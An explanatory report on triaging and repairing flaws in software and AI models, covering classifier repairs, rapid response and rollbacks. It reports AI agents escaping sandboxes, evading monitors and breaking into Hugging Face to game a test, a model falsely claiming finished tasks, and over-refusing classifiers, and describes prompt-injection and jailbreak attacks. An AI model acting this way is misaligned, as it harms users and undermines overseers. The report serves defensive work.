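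Organizations typically close about 15% of their open vulnerabilities each month, whatever the size of their network, according to later Cyentia data in GRC Outlook. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, puts the figure at about 10%. If no new vulnerabilities appeared, a team that closed 15% a month would still have 14% of its original backlog after a year, and a team that closed 10% would have 28%.

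A team that repairs 15% of its backlog may not sustain that rate as the backlog grows. The 15% finding compares different organizations, and those with more vulnerabilities tend to have more staff. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, which uses four years of records from 10,000 organizations, suggests that teams don't keep pace. The volume of critical vulnerabilities rose 6.5-fold, and the share still open after a week increased. Qualys sells tools for this work, but Verizon's annual study of data breaches found a similar slowdown, with the median time to patch rising from 32 to 43 days, according to Tenable's *Key Findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

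A typical organization could nonetheless keep up with the worst flaws. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9* compares the 15% monthly capacity with the 1.5% needed to keep up with additions to the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. But the list omits about 94% of the vulnerabilities with reliable evidence of exploitation.

Repairs also wait for reasons other than a lack of staff. In a survey of 308 security workers, 28% blamed the risk of breaking something and 22% a lack of time, according to OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026). Of the teams with a dedicated group or role for AI threats, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of the others. This is only a correlation, and teams that can afford such a role probably also have more money for repairs.

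### The flood of 2026

In 2026 AI made software flaws much cheaper to find, but people still had to check most of the findings. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides for an October talk, includes an estimate by the company Contrast Security. In that estimate, an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about nine cents per finding. Reviewing them at half an hour each cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding, before any repairs.

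NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, was among the first to stop trying to handle every entry. Its analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products to the public catalogue of software flaws. They processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Submissions had grown by 263% in five years and rose by almost another third in early 2026. "Our ability to keep up is just not there", said NIST's Harold Booth, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). In April NIST (2026) announced that it would analyse only entries that meet certain criteria, and moved its old backlog into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely calculating its own severity score for flaws that already had one.

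NIST came close to formally accepting an entire backlog. It published its reasons, kept known exploited flaws out of the backlog, and lets anyone ask by email for an entry to be reconsidered. It did not set a date for revisiting the other entries.

The curl project shows how a surge in reports affects a small team. In September 2025, its seven security maintainers received three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). By May 2026 they received more than one a day, most of them long and detailed. Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them, and *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) says that a growing list of possible security problems "takes a mental toll". For several days in October, about ten reports arrived each day, about 20 times the rate a year earlier, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of October 24.

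The project had already tried to reduce the number of reports. It stopped paying for them at the start of February, when many were worthless inventions by chatbots. Within about two months, reports were again arriving in large numbers, and most were now good enough to need proper attention. The project then tried to make reports less work to handle. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that since October 26, researchers have had to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and repair them. More than 90% of past submissions were in or below that range. The risk is that a reporter underestimates a serious flaw and publishes it before a maintainer has looked at it.

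The maintainers also adopted a stricter definition of a vulnerability. In November a scanning service run by Anthropic sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. They confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and the last had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. A stricter definition lowers the count of vulnerabilities without making the program safer, but the project still intends to fix the ordinary bugs.

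If the maintainers had ignored the flood of reports from AI, they would have missed a high-severity flaw in curl. Stenberg's letter of November 14 mentions that Anthropic had recently found it. As of May, the project had not published a high-severity flaw since October 2023.

Project Glasswing produced far more findings. In its first weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Separately, the company used its model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094, or 62% of those checked, were as serious as the model had rated them.

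By May 22, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. The count was early, since maintainers normally get 90 days, and it probably missed some unannounced patches. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to design patches. Slower reporting delays the reports without fixing any of the flaws. VulnCheck later found that only 126 of the findings had been published as catalogue entries.

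Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, now uses a two-week cycle for repairs to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Engineers spend the first week building a release and checking that it starts, and the second testing it on many kinds of hardware. A new cycle begins every week, so releases come out weekly. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule*, notes that customers who can't wait may install a version after one week, before Canonical has finished testing it. The company also aims to offer a workaround, where a safe one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public. Part of its workload comes from a change in how flaws are counted, because the kernel's developers now assign their own catalogue numbers and give one to almost any bug that could affect a running system.

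So far, attacks have not grown as fast as the number of vulnerabilities found. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 8,539 new vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, but the number of newly exploited ones stayed at about 40. A team that patches every vulnerability rated high or critical would do twice the work to stop roughly the same number of attacks.

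Flaws found by AI are no safer to ignore than others. VulnCheck examined 1,061 of them and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. The firm also found that the median time from publication to known exploitation had fallen from 120 days to 80. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that they left alone at first. Cyentia found that 38% of exploitation attempts used vulnerabilities more than ten years old.

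### Tens of thousands of AI incidents

AI developers now have a similar problem with their own models' behaviour. In *Scoop: Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, an Axios article published on September 26, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Her unnamed sources counted any case in which a model took a step that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Examples included escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites, trying to get round monitors and setting up message boards for other agents.

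The total combines very different events. Some happened in real use and others in internal tests, including tests in which the company was trying to make the model misbehave. The total includes both failed and successful attempts. Most of the events were not known to have caused harm outside the companies, so many were test findings rather than incidents in the strict sense. The total also includes much more serious events, such as the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems to improve their results on a cybersecurity test.

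Companies run so many tests that large totals are unsurprising. Mills notes that Anthropic and others conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and cites Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, it takes about 1.3 million runs to produce 20,000 events. With 400,000 runs, the rate would have to be 5%. Either is possible if the total combines several companies and several kinds of misbehaviour. But the 1.5% comes from adversarial tests and doesn't apply to ordinary runs.

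The events that matter most may be a small part of a total that combines testing and real use. Suppose tests produce 20,000 events in a month, and customers' agents misbehave once in a million runs. At ten million runs a day, real use adds 300 events that month, or about 1.5% of the total, but those are the events that put a customer's files or a stranger's data at risk. A company that doubled its testing would nearly double the total, even if its models had become no more dangerous.

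The number is still useful for planning the work. At ten minutes each, reading 20,000 records takes about 3,300 hours, or 83 working weeks for one person. If the events came from 60 causes and a reviewer read 20 examples of each, the reading would take 200 hours. Grouping events by cause could hide a break-in at a real company among 2,000 harmless sandbox escapes, so a person should read every record in which a model reached a system outside the test.

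OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. Unlike a cut in testing, such a pause can reduce the number of new flaws, provided the company uses the time to find out what caused the old ones.

### A triage procedure for model findings

The curl project publicly labels every incoming report "ASSESS" until a maintainer decides whether it describes a vulnerability and how severe it is, then replaces the label with one such as "NONE" or "LOW". Anyone can comment, and the maintainers will reassess a finding if someone objects convincingly (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). An AI developer could use the same system for ordinary errors, though it would have to keep reports of working jailbreaks private. Assessing a model flaw also takes more steps than assessing a software flaw, because the developer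 has to measure how often it occurs as well as find its cause.

1. **Reproduce it.** Run the reported input again with the same model version, system prompt, tools and safeguards. If it doesn't fail, record the number of attempts.
2. **Measure the rate.** Count failures over a few hundred runs, including reworded versions of the input. Record the range that the count allows as well as the average.
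3. **Merge duplicates by cause.** Apply a trial repair for one finding to the others that resemble it. Those that stop failing can share an entry. Keep their original prompts as separate tests, because a later change might bring back only one of them.
4. **Check exposure.** List the products and versions that contain the flaw, what their tools can reach, and how many uses a month it could affect.
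5. **Score it.** Estimate the expected harm of an ordinary failure, and give a jailbreak a severity level. A model can propose scores, but a person should check the high ones, since reviewers in Project Glasswing lowered or rejected more than a third.
6. **Assign or accept it.** Give the finding to a named person with a deadline, or have someone with the authority to do so record an acceptance.
7. **Set a review date.** Choose a date or the next model release, whichever comes first. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 about twelve weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 ten weeks after that, so a yearly review would have skipped two models.

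### Five findings worked through

An invented company sells an assistant that reads and sends email for 20,000 customers. Its engineers have seven working days between them this week, and five findings have arrived:

- **A:** Hidden text in an email makes the assistant forward the user's messages to a stranger.
- **B:** Hidden text in a calendar invitation does the same.
- **C:** The assistant reports that it has sent a reply when it has only saved a draft.
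- **D:** A contractor has privately reported a universal jailbreak that gets the assistant to write attack code.
- **E:** A user who wrote in Portuguese got an answer in Spanish.

The engineers reproduce the first four. For A and B, they try a confirmation screen that appears before the assistant writes to a new address. Each attack then fails in all 200 further attempts, so the engineers merge the two findings into one entry. The result shows that one control can limit both attacks, but it doesn't prove that they have the same cause inside the model.

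| Finding | Failures in tests | Exposure in 30 days | Score | Decision | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: 30 of 200; B: 24 of 200 | 20,000 customers | $150,000 | Add the confirmation screen (2 days' work) | In 30 days |
| C | 8 of 400 | 1,000,000 replies | $60,000 | Accept for a week, then repair (3 days' work) | In 7 days |
| D | 45 of 50 | All users | High severity | Retrain the classifier (5 days' work) | In 14 days, or at once if it leaks |
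| E | 0 of 300 | 50,000 conversations | At most $50 | Accept | Next model release |

The $150,000 assumes that criminals will try the email attack on one customer in 1,000. That makes 20 customers, of whom three (15%) would lose their messages, at a cost of $50,000 each. The company doesn't add a separate amount for B, because it expects a criminal to use whichever route works better. For C, 2% of a million replies is 20,000 false reports, at $3 each. For E, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1%, so at most 500 people a month get an answer in the wrong language. At ten cents each, those answers cost at most $50 a month, which is less than further investigation would cost.

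Repairing A and B prevents about $75,000 of expected monthly harm per day of work, compared with $20,000 for C. Measurement error wouldn't change their order. Because C's rate is based on only eight failures, the true rate could be as high as 3.9%, but even then a day spent on C would prevent only $39,000. The guess about how often criminals try the attack matters much more. If they tried it on one customer in 10,000, the figure for A and B would fall to $7,500 a day, and C should come first.

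D has no dollar value to compare with the others, but the company puts it ahead of C because a leak could make it critical overnight. Waiting a week to repair C costs about $14,000 in expected harm, and the person who signs the acceptance should see that number. A manager could reasonably fix C first if the contractor had needed months to find the jailbreak, since anyone else would be unlikely to find it in the next few days.

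### Where the software methods stop working

Software teams share much of the work of triage. Once someone has analysed a flaw in the public catalogue, thousands of organizations can look up the result. AI developers have no such catalogue for jailbreaks and misbehaviour, so each has to reproduce, measure and score its findings alone, and two companies may not notice that they are working on the same flaw. Without a common record of attacks, they also can't calculate coverage, though a developer can partly make up for this by studying its own incidents. If 12 of 20 incidents in a quarter came from flaws that were already in the backlog, triage ranked those flaws too low, and testing missed the flaws behind the other eight.

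Counting open findings is also a poor way to measure progress when each finding is a failure that occurs in some fraction of uses. A repair that cuts a failure from 3% of uses to 0.5% prevents five-sixths of the harm, but the finding stays open, so the count doesn't change. A developer can also track the total expected harm of its open findings. Each new model can change all the rates, so the developer has to measure the whole backlog again.

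The most serious difference is that attackers can easily move to the flaws left open. Coverage is calculated as if the set of 500 exploited flaws could not change. Suppose a team fixes 300 of them, and half of the blocked attackers switch to other open flaws that nobody would otherwise have used. Attackers then exploit 350 flaws instead of 200, so 60% coverage has reduced attacks by only 30%.

Attackers of other software also switch flaws, but a flaw in a mail server is a poor substitute for one in a payroll system. Universal jailbreaks are almost perfect substitutes for one another because each gives access to the same model. If a developer knows of ten and blocks nine, its backlog shrinks by 90%, but an attacker who has the tenth can still do everything they could before. The fixes help only to the extent that they make a working jailbreak harder to find. When the assistant mistakes a draft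 for a sent message, there is no attacker to switch to another flaw, so fixing 60% of such errors, weighted by harm, removes 60% of the harm. Ranking findings one by one therefore suits failures that don't involve an attacker. Against attackers, a developer is better off using its limited time on controls that many attacks have to pass, such as the confirmation screen in the email and calendar invitation attacks.

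## What it takes to repair a flaw in a model

The confirmation screen in the email example keeps messages from reaching strangers, but the assistant still obeys hidden instructions. If the company removed the screen, both attacks would work again. The definition of a repair matters because a company that records the screen as one will close the finding and stop working on the flaw.

### Repair, mitigation and compensating control

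A repair changes the faulty part of a system so that the bad behaviour no longer occurs above a stated rate anywhere in its class. Mitigation is a broader term for anything that makes a flaw appear less often or do less harm, including an attempted repair that only partly works. A compensating control is a mitigation that leaves the faulty part unchanged and limits the harm from outside it, as the confirmation screen does.

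Chamilo, a program for running online courses, had a flaw that let attackers upload files and use them to run commands on the server. As a stopgap, or compensating control, its developers first blocked direct access to the upload folders. Sixteen days later they released the repair, a change to the upload code that filters out dangerous files. Qi, Li and Wang (2026) describe the case in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* and warn that people who keep relying on a stopgap after the repair arrives may disrupt normal use for no benefit.

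Whether a change to an AI system counts as a repair or a compensating control depends on which part is at fault. If a jailbreak gets past a safeguard classifier, retraining the classifier repairs the classifier. The model behind it can still write the attack code, so for the model the retraining is only a compensating control. A developer that announces a repair should therefore name the part it changed.

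### The means of repair

Programmers fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing the lines that cause it. AI developers have six main substitutes for this, and only further training and a new model change the weights. The table's times for classifiers come from published cases, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Means | Typical time | What it reaches | Common side effects | How to undo it |
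|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch, for comparison | Hours to months | Every copy that installs it | May break other functions | Reinstall the old version |
| System prompt edit | Hours to days | Products that use that prompt | More refusals | Restore the old text |
| Classifier update | 16 hours to several weeks | All the traffic it screens | Blocks more harmless requests | Restore the old classifier |
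| Narrower tool permissions | Hours to days | One agent or product | The agent can do less | Grant the permission again |
| Account restrictions | Minutes to days | Selected users | Locks out innocent people | Reopen the account |
| Further training | Weeks | Every use of the model | Can change unrelated behaviour | Return to the old weights |
| New model | Months | Customers who switch | Brings its own flaws | Keep the old model available |

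A system prompt can prevent many failures with little effort. The one on Anthropic's website prevented about nine in ten of Claude Fable 5.1's failures on plainly harmful requests. Narrowing an agent's permissions is the most dependable method, because an agent that cannot send email cannot leak anything by email, whatever an attacker writes. But the agent also can no longer do the tasks that needed those permissions.

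Retraining the main model is expensive. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why companies increasingly rely on a small, separate classifier that they can retrain on its own. A sensible developer combines fixes, for example by switching off a tool today, updating the classifier next week and training the flaw out of the next model. The developer should then switch the tool back on, which is easy to forget.

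### One day for ChatGPT Agent, two weeks for Fable 5

OpenAI fixed two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, within one business day of hearing about them. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, found them in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. Both were conventional software flaws, and CAISI at first thought they were useless to attackers because of other protections. It then combined them with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, in an attack that worked about half the time.

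OpenAI's account does not describe the fix, but it was probably quick because some of the flaws were conventional. Engineers can find, change and test the code or configuration behind such flaws in hours. A chain of attacks also fails if any one step fails, so OpenAI did not need to make the agent immune to hijacking. It could hardly have done that in a day, since five months later it still thought prompt injection in its Atlas browser might never be fully solved. The fix closed one route from a hijacked agent to the user's accounts, but another conventional flaw could open a new one.

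Flaws in a single product can need different kinds of repair. The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports about OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers. Some of the flaws were configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without any moderation, which classifier training would not have fixed. The two teams met about once a week from May to August. By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and developing one set off many warnings that would probably have got a real attacker banned.

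Repairing the classifier on Claude Fable 5 took Anthropic about two weeks in June 2026, while a government order kept the model offline. Amazon researchers had found a prompting technique that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize this behaviour and reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which are uses that Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers should not block.

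Training was probably a small part of those two weeks. In Anthropic's earlier experiment with jailbreaks sorted by date, building and evaluating a new classifier took less than three hours. In June, the company also had to review Amazon's evidence with the government and other partners, decide what the classifier should block, and let CAISI test the result. Developers may therefore speed up repairs more by agreeing in advance who decides and who tests than by training faster.

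This repair also had limited benefit. When the classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. A blocked user could therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8 unless other safeguards prevent it. Programmers whose harmless requests trigger the classifier also get this less capable model.

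Anthropic could have worked faster by hiding its safeguards from users, as it did with one group of them when it launched Fable 5. It explained why in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Attackers can probe a safeguard they can see, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which makes it quicker to release and less likely to block innocent requests. Two days after the launch, Anthropic called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that users would see whenever these safeguards were triggered. That was the right decision because users can't judge an answer properly if they don't know it came from a weaker model, but it makes later repairs slower.

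### Rapid response

Rapid response is a method of repairing a classifier after seeing only a few examples of an attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed it after noticing that people often broke new defences within hours of their release. It works as follows:

1. The developer finds a jailbreak that has succeeded.
2. A language model summarizes the trick behind it and writes many variants that apply the same trick to other harmful requests.
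3. The developer trains the classifier on these variants, mixed with harmless requests so that it also learns what to let through.
4. The developer adjusts the classifier's threshold so that it refuses about as many requests as before.

The researchers tried this on six kinds of jailbreak and three language models, generating 1,000 variants for each kind. After the classifier learned from a single example of each kind, the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds fell by 99.6%. They also tested altered versions, such as a request in Morse code when the example had used a different cipher, and the success rate of these fell by 93.6%.

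Most of the improvement came from the variants. When the classifier was trained on the observed examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over both kinds of test. Training with 1,000 variants for each kind of jailbreak reduced this to 1.3%. In a simpler repair, a language model wrote text patterns for a filter to match. This also worked well on attacks like the observed ones but much less well on altered versions, because the patterns mostly captured what the examples looked like.

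Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the test made the method look better than it should, because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection of chats. The researchers also assumed that the developer could recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards, and their attackers did not study the new classifier and adapt to it. They caution that rapid response suits flaws where a single failure does little damage, because the repair can begin only after an attack has succeeded.

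Later results support the method but show that it needs constant upkeep. In Anthropic's experiment, the success rate of later attacks fell about 21-fold, close to the drop Peng and colleagues found for altered versions. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that a detector trained on one month of labelled conversations got worse over the next nine months as successful jailbreaks changed, so a repaired classifier goes out of date even if nobody modifies it.

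Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used a more automated version in a commercial product since April 2026. Ming and colleagues describe the process, which starts with staff spending about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new topic such as gambling, the harmless examples deal with the same topic, so the classifier has to learn the difference between helping someone gamble and discouraging it. Writing the examples takes about five hours, checking them takes three and training takes six, for a total of 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs a second stage of training. Doing the same work by hand took 40 to 90 hours.

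Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further help. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little written material, and staff took over. It failed because the models that write its training examples are weak in such languages. The system also handles only single exchanges, so it offers little protection against attacks that build up over a long conversation.

Two of the repairs corrected opposite errors. For gambling, the old classifier caught only 43% of harmful requests, and the new one caught 99%. For requests framed as role play, the old classifier already caught 97% of harmful requests but also blocked 67% of harmless ones, which the repair cut to 2%. When the researchers kept more of the easy training examples on the wrong side of the gambling question, the classifier still caught 97% of harmful requests but wrongly blocked 8% of harmless ones instead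 of 1.5%.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a classifier that updates itself when it detects unfamiliar prompts, with little loss of what it had already learned. Such a classifier can repair only the flaws exposed by prompts it detects as unfamiliar. When Ming and colleagues tested it on misinformation about territorial claims, the wording did not look unusual, so it never updated. It scored 19 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed threats and false alarms, while Sangfor's classifier scored 99.

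Some repairs change how a classifier works instead of adding examples. Anthropic's classifiers learn from examples that language models generate from a written set of rules, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the company can respond to a new threat by rewriting the rules and generating new examples. The first version judged the model's answers without looking at the rest of the conversation. An answer can look innocent without its question, so Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had the new version judge the two together. Classifiers that need little compute now screen everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. The system refuses 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. An attack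 that got such answers to seven questions would still count as a failure by that measure, so the result is evidence only against jailbreaks that work on all eight.

### How repairs fail

Programmers often fix the reported instance of a flaw and miss others of the same kind. Linux developers once had to fix a file system that read a count of entries from a disk, because a very large count could cause an error. They added a check that rejected any count above a maximum. But the program could read some very large counts as negative numbers, which passed the check. Eighteen days later, a second patch stopped the program from reading any count as negative.

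Qi and colleagues found 25,113 catalogued flaws with patches in open-source software, of which 1,646 had more than one patch. Of these, 641 had an earlier patch that was incomplete, and 119 had a patch that introduced a new bug. Incomplete repairs were therefore 2.6% of the total, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 12% in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025). The 2.6% figure is probably an undercount because, as they also point out, catalogue entries usually link only to the patch meant to fix the flaw and leave out later corrections.

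Liu and colleagues studied 26 incomplete repairs in the Linux kernel and found that they commonly failed because developers treated the symptom of a crash instead of its cause, overlooked similar code elsewhere, or made a new mistake in the repair. Most of the failures went unnoticed for between 50 and 200 days, while users could reasonably believe they were safe.

Defences for language models have failed far more often against attacks adapted to them than in their original tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The original tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences against prompt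 injection, one that marks trusted text with special symbols and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones.

These numbers are not directly comparable with the software figures, because Nasr and colleagues chose defences to attack, while Qi and colleagues counted failures that came to light in ordinary use. The attackers also had plenty of computing power, and the researchers did not try to measure how much effort a real criminal would need to get past each defence. A company would normally combine several defences and close the accounts of people who kept trying. The study is still strong evidence that a low success rate for old attacks gives almost no indication of how often new ones will succeed. A developer that tests a repair only on the prompts in the original report is relying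 on results from old attacks.

A repair can also be lost in the next version. Software developers usually keep the repaired code, but they sometimes forget to copy a patch into another edition of the program. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw that the main Linux developers had fixed but that remained in one release of Ubuntu. A language model has no repaired lines of code to copy, so its developer has to repeat the relevant training on the new model and check that it worked. Good behaviour in one model doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in the next. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task about four times as often as GPT-5.4.

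Sangfor avoids much of this problem by training each new classifier from the same starting point on the examples kept from every earlier repair. Its release rule allows the score on any earlier threat to drop by up to five points from one version to the next. Five such drops could add up to 25 points, so a developer should also compare each version with the best earlier one. In practice the losses were small. The score on attacks written in classical Chinese fell from 96.7 after the repair to 96.2 five versions later.

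Repairs can damage behaviour that nobody was trying to change. When Sangfor trained its classifier on gambling content, its score on a public benchmark for content moderation fell from 77.8 to 73.8, then mostly recovered in the next version. In Linux, a spelling mistake in one security patch left a different piece of data exposed, and nobody noticed for 1,564 days.

The most common problem with safeguards is that they also catch harmless requests. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that a weaker model answered even "What is protein?", though the question worked normally a few days later. Overly broad safeguards can also hide other flaws from testers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, several organizations could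 not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, it did so every time.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic then spent several weeks repairing the safeguard. The company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, produced new training examples and retrained it. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and potentially dangerous requests, but gave no figure for how often it missed them before and after the repair. Loosening a filter also reduces false alarms, so readers can't tell from the 85% drop alone whether the classifier became more accurate or only more permissive.

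### A closing test

A developer needs a consistent way to decide when it can close a finding. A closing test for a repair should have four parts, since each can reveal a failure that the others would miss:

1. **The original attack.** Run the reported attack on the version that customers use. To show that it succeeds less than 1% of the time takes about 300 clean attempts.
2. **Fresh variants.** Ask people who did not build the repair to get round it, and tell them how it works. Count the separate techniques they try, because 1,000 rewordings of one trick are still one trick. Even if 30 independent techniques all fail, up to 10% of such techniques might still work.
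3. **Harmless requests.** Run the old and new versions on the same sample of ordinary requests. If the old version wrongly refuses 0.05%, a sample of 2,000 will contain about one refusal, too few to reveal a doubling. A sample of 100,000 would show a rise from about 50 to about 100.
4. **The next release.** Repeat the other three parts on the next model before it goes on sale.

A finding that passes the first three parts is resolved only for the current version. The developer should keep the prompts and reopen the finding if the next model fails on them.

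Anthropic reports that the Fable 5 classifier blocks over 99% of attempts at the original attack, but does not say how many attempts it tested. If 1% of attempts got through and each were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and 99 blocked attempts from one account should also attract attention.

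Much less is known about new variants of Amazon's technique. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's announcement includes no success rates and no information on whether CAISI tried new variants. CAISI was also not entirely independent of the repair, because it is part of the government, which worked closely with Anthropic on the new classifier. Without results from variants, the public evidence supports recording this flaw as mitigated but not as resolved.

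Anthropic disclosed that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often, but not how much more often. The size of the increase matters because so many people use the model for programming. If they sent a million harmless coding requests a day, a rise in false alarms from 1% to 1.5% would affect another 5,000 of them. A customer deciding whether to rely on Fable 5 could not tell from the announcement whether the true increase was smaller or ten times larger.

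The release of Fable 5.1 in September complicated the last part of the test, because Anthropic changed its rules as well as its model. Every user may now ask Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, which was most of what Amazon's technique had got Fable 5 to do. Of the output Amazon obtained, only the code that demonstrated an exploit would still break the rules. A developer that reran the whole attack and counted every answer as a failure would wrongly conclude that the flaw had returned, so someone has to update the old tests whenever the policy changes. The closest published check on Fable 5.1, the red teaming by Trajectory Labs, did not repeat Amazon's attack.

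## Rolling back or withdrawing a system in use

Repairing a model can take weeks. If a flaw is too dangerous to leave in place that long, the developer can take the flawed version out of use, partly or completely. It can do so in four ways, listed from mildest to most severe.

| Action | What happens | What users lose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The developer returns to an earlier version of the model or its safeguards | The improvements in the new version | GPT-4o in April 2025 |
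| Restriction | The version keeps running, but fewer people can use it or it can do less | Some functions, or access for some users | Claude Mythos 5 in late June 2026 |
| Suspension | The system goes offline, and the developer intends to bring it back | The whole system for a time | Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 |
| Withdrawal | The system leaves service with no equivalent in its place | The whole system for good | GPT-4o in ChatGPT in February 2026 |

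The order is approximate. Closing ten abusive accounts is a restriction that hardly anyone notices, while a rollback can break a product that depends on a feature of the new version.

A rollback is easy if the earlier version still works and few people rely on the new one. Staged rollout makes both more likely. The developer releases a change to a growing share of users and checks the results before each increase, so most people are still using the old version when a problem appears.

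### How software companies contain a bad update

Software companies often send an update first to a small "canary" group. They put new functions behind feature switches, which let engineers turn a function off from a central server without installing anything. Automatic stop conditions halt the rollout if a measure such as the crash rate passes a set limit. They also keep the previous version ready to run.

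In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update without releasing it to a small group first. Its program Falcon runs deep inside Windows computers and monitors them for attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of the program in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters, and customers could keep some computers one or two versions behind. But the small data files that define which behaviour Falcon looks for went to everyone at once, and on July 19 one of these files made Windows crash.

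The file CrowdStrike released on July 19, 2024, required its Falcon security software to examine 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the mismatch had caused no trouble in testing or in several previous releases. The new file required a specific value, so the software tried to read past the end of its input list. CrowdStrike reverted the file after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed. About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by July 29.

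A canary group would probably have revealed this fault within minutes, because the crashes were immediate and obvious. CrowdStrike has since added canary testing and staged releases to successively larger groups, with a waiting period at each stage, and has given customers more control over when updates arrive.

CrowdStrike had a reason to send these files quickly, because they help customers detect new attacks. An AI developer has the same reason to hurry when it updates a classifier to block a new jailbreak. If it stages the update over a week, attackers can keep opening accounts until they get one that still has the old classifier, but a mistake in an update sent to everyone at once could block millions of harmless requests. A sensible compromise is to run the new classifier on all traffic for a few hours without letting it block anything, and count the requests it would have blocked.

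### What a small first group can detect

Suppose a new version fails once in 10,000 sessions and the service has a million sessions a day. A group with 1% of the traffic has 10,000 sessions a day, so it should see one failure a day on average. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n sessions is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

This comes to 63% after one day, 86% after two and 95% after three. A larger group finds the flaw sooner:

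| Share of traffic | Expected failures a day | Time for a 95% chance of at least one | Further failures if the developer takes two days to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 3 days | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 7 hours | 20 |
| 100% | 100 | 43 minutes | 200 |

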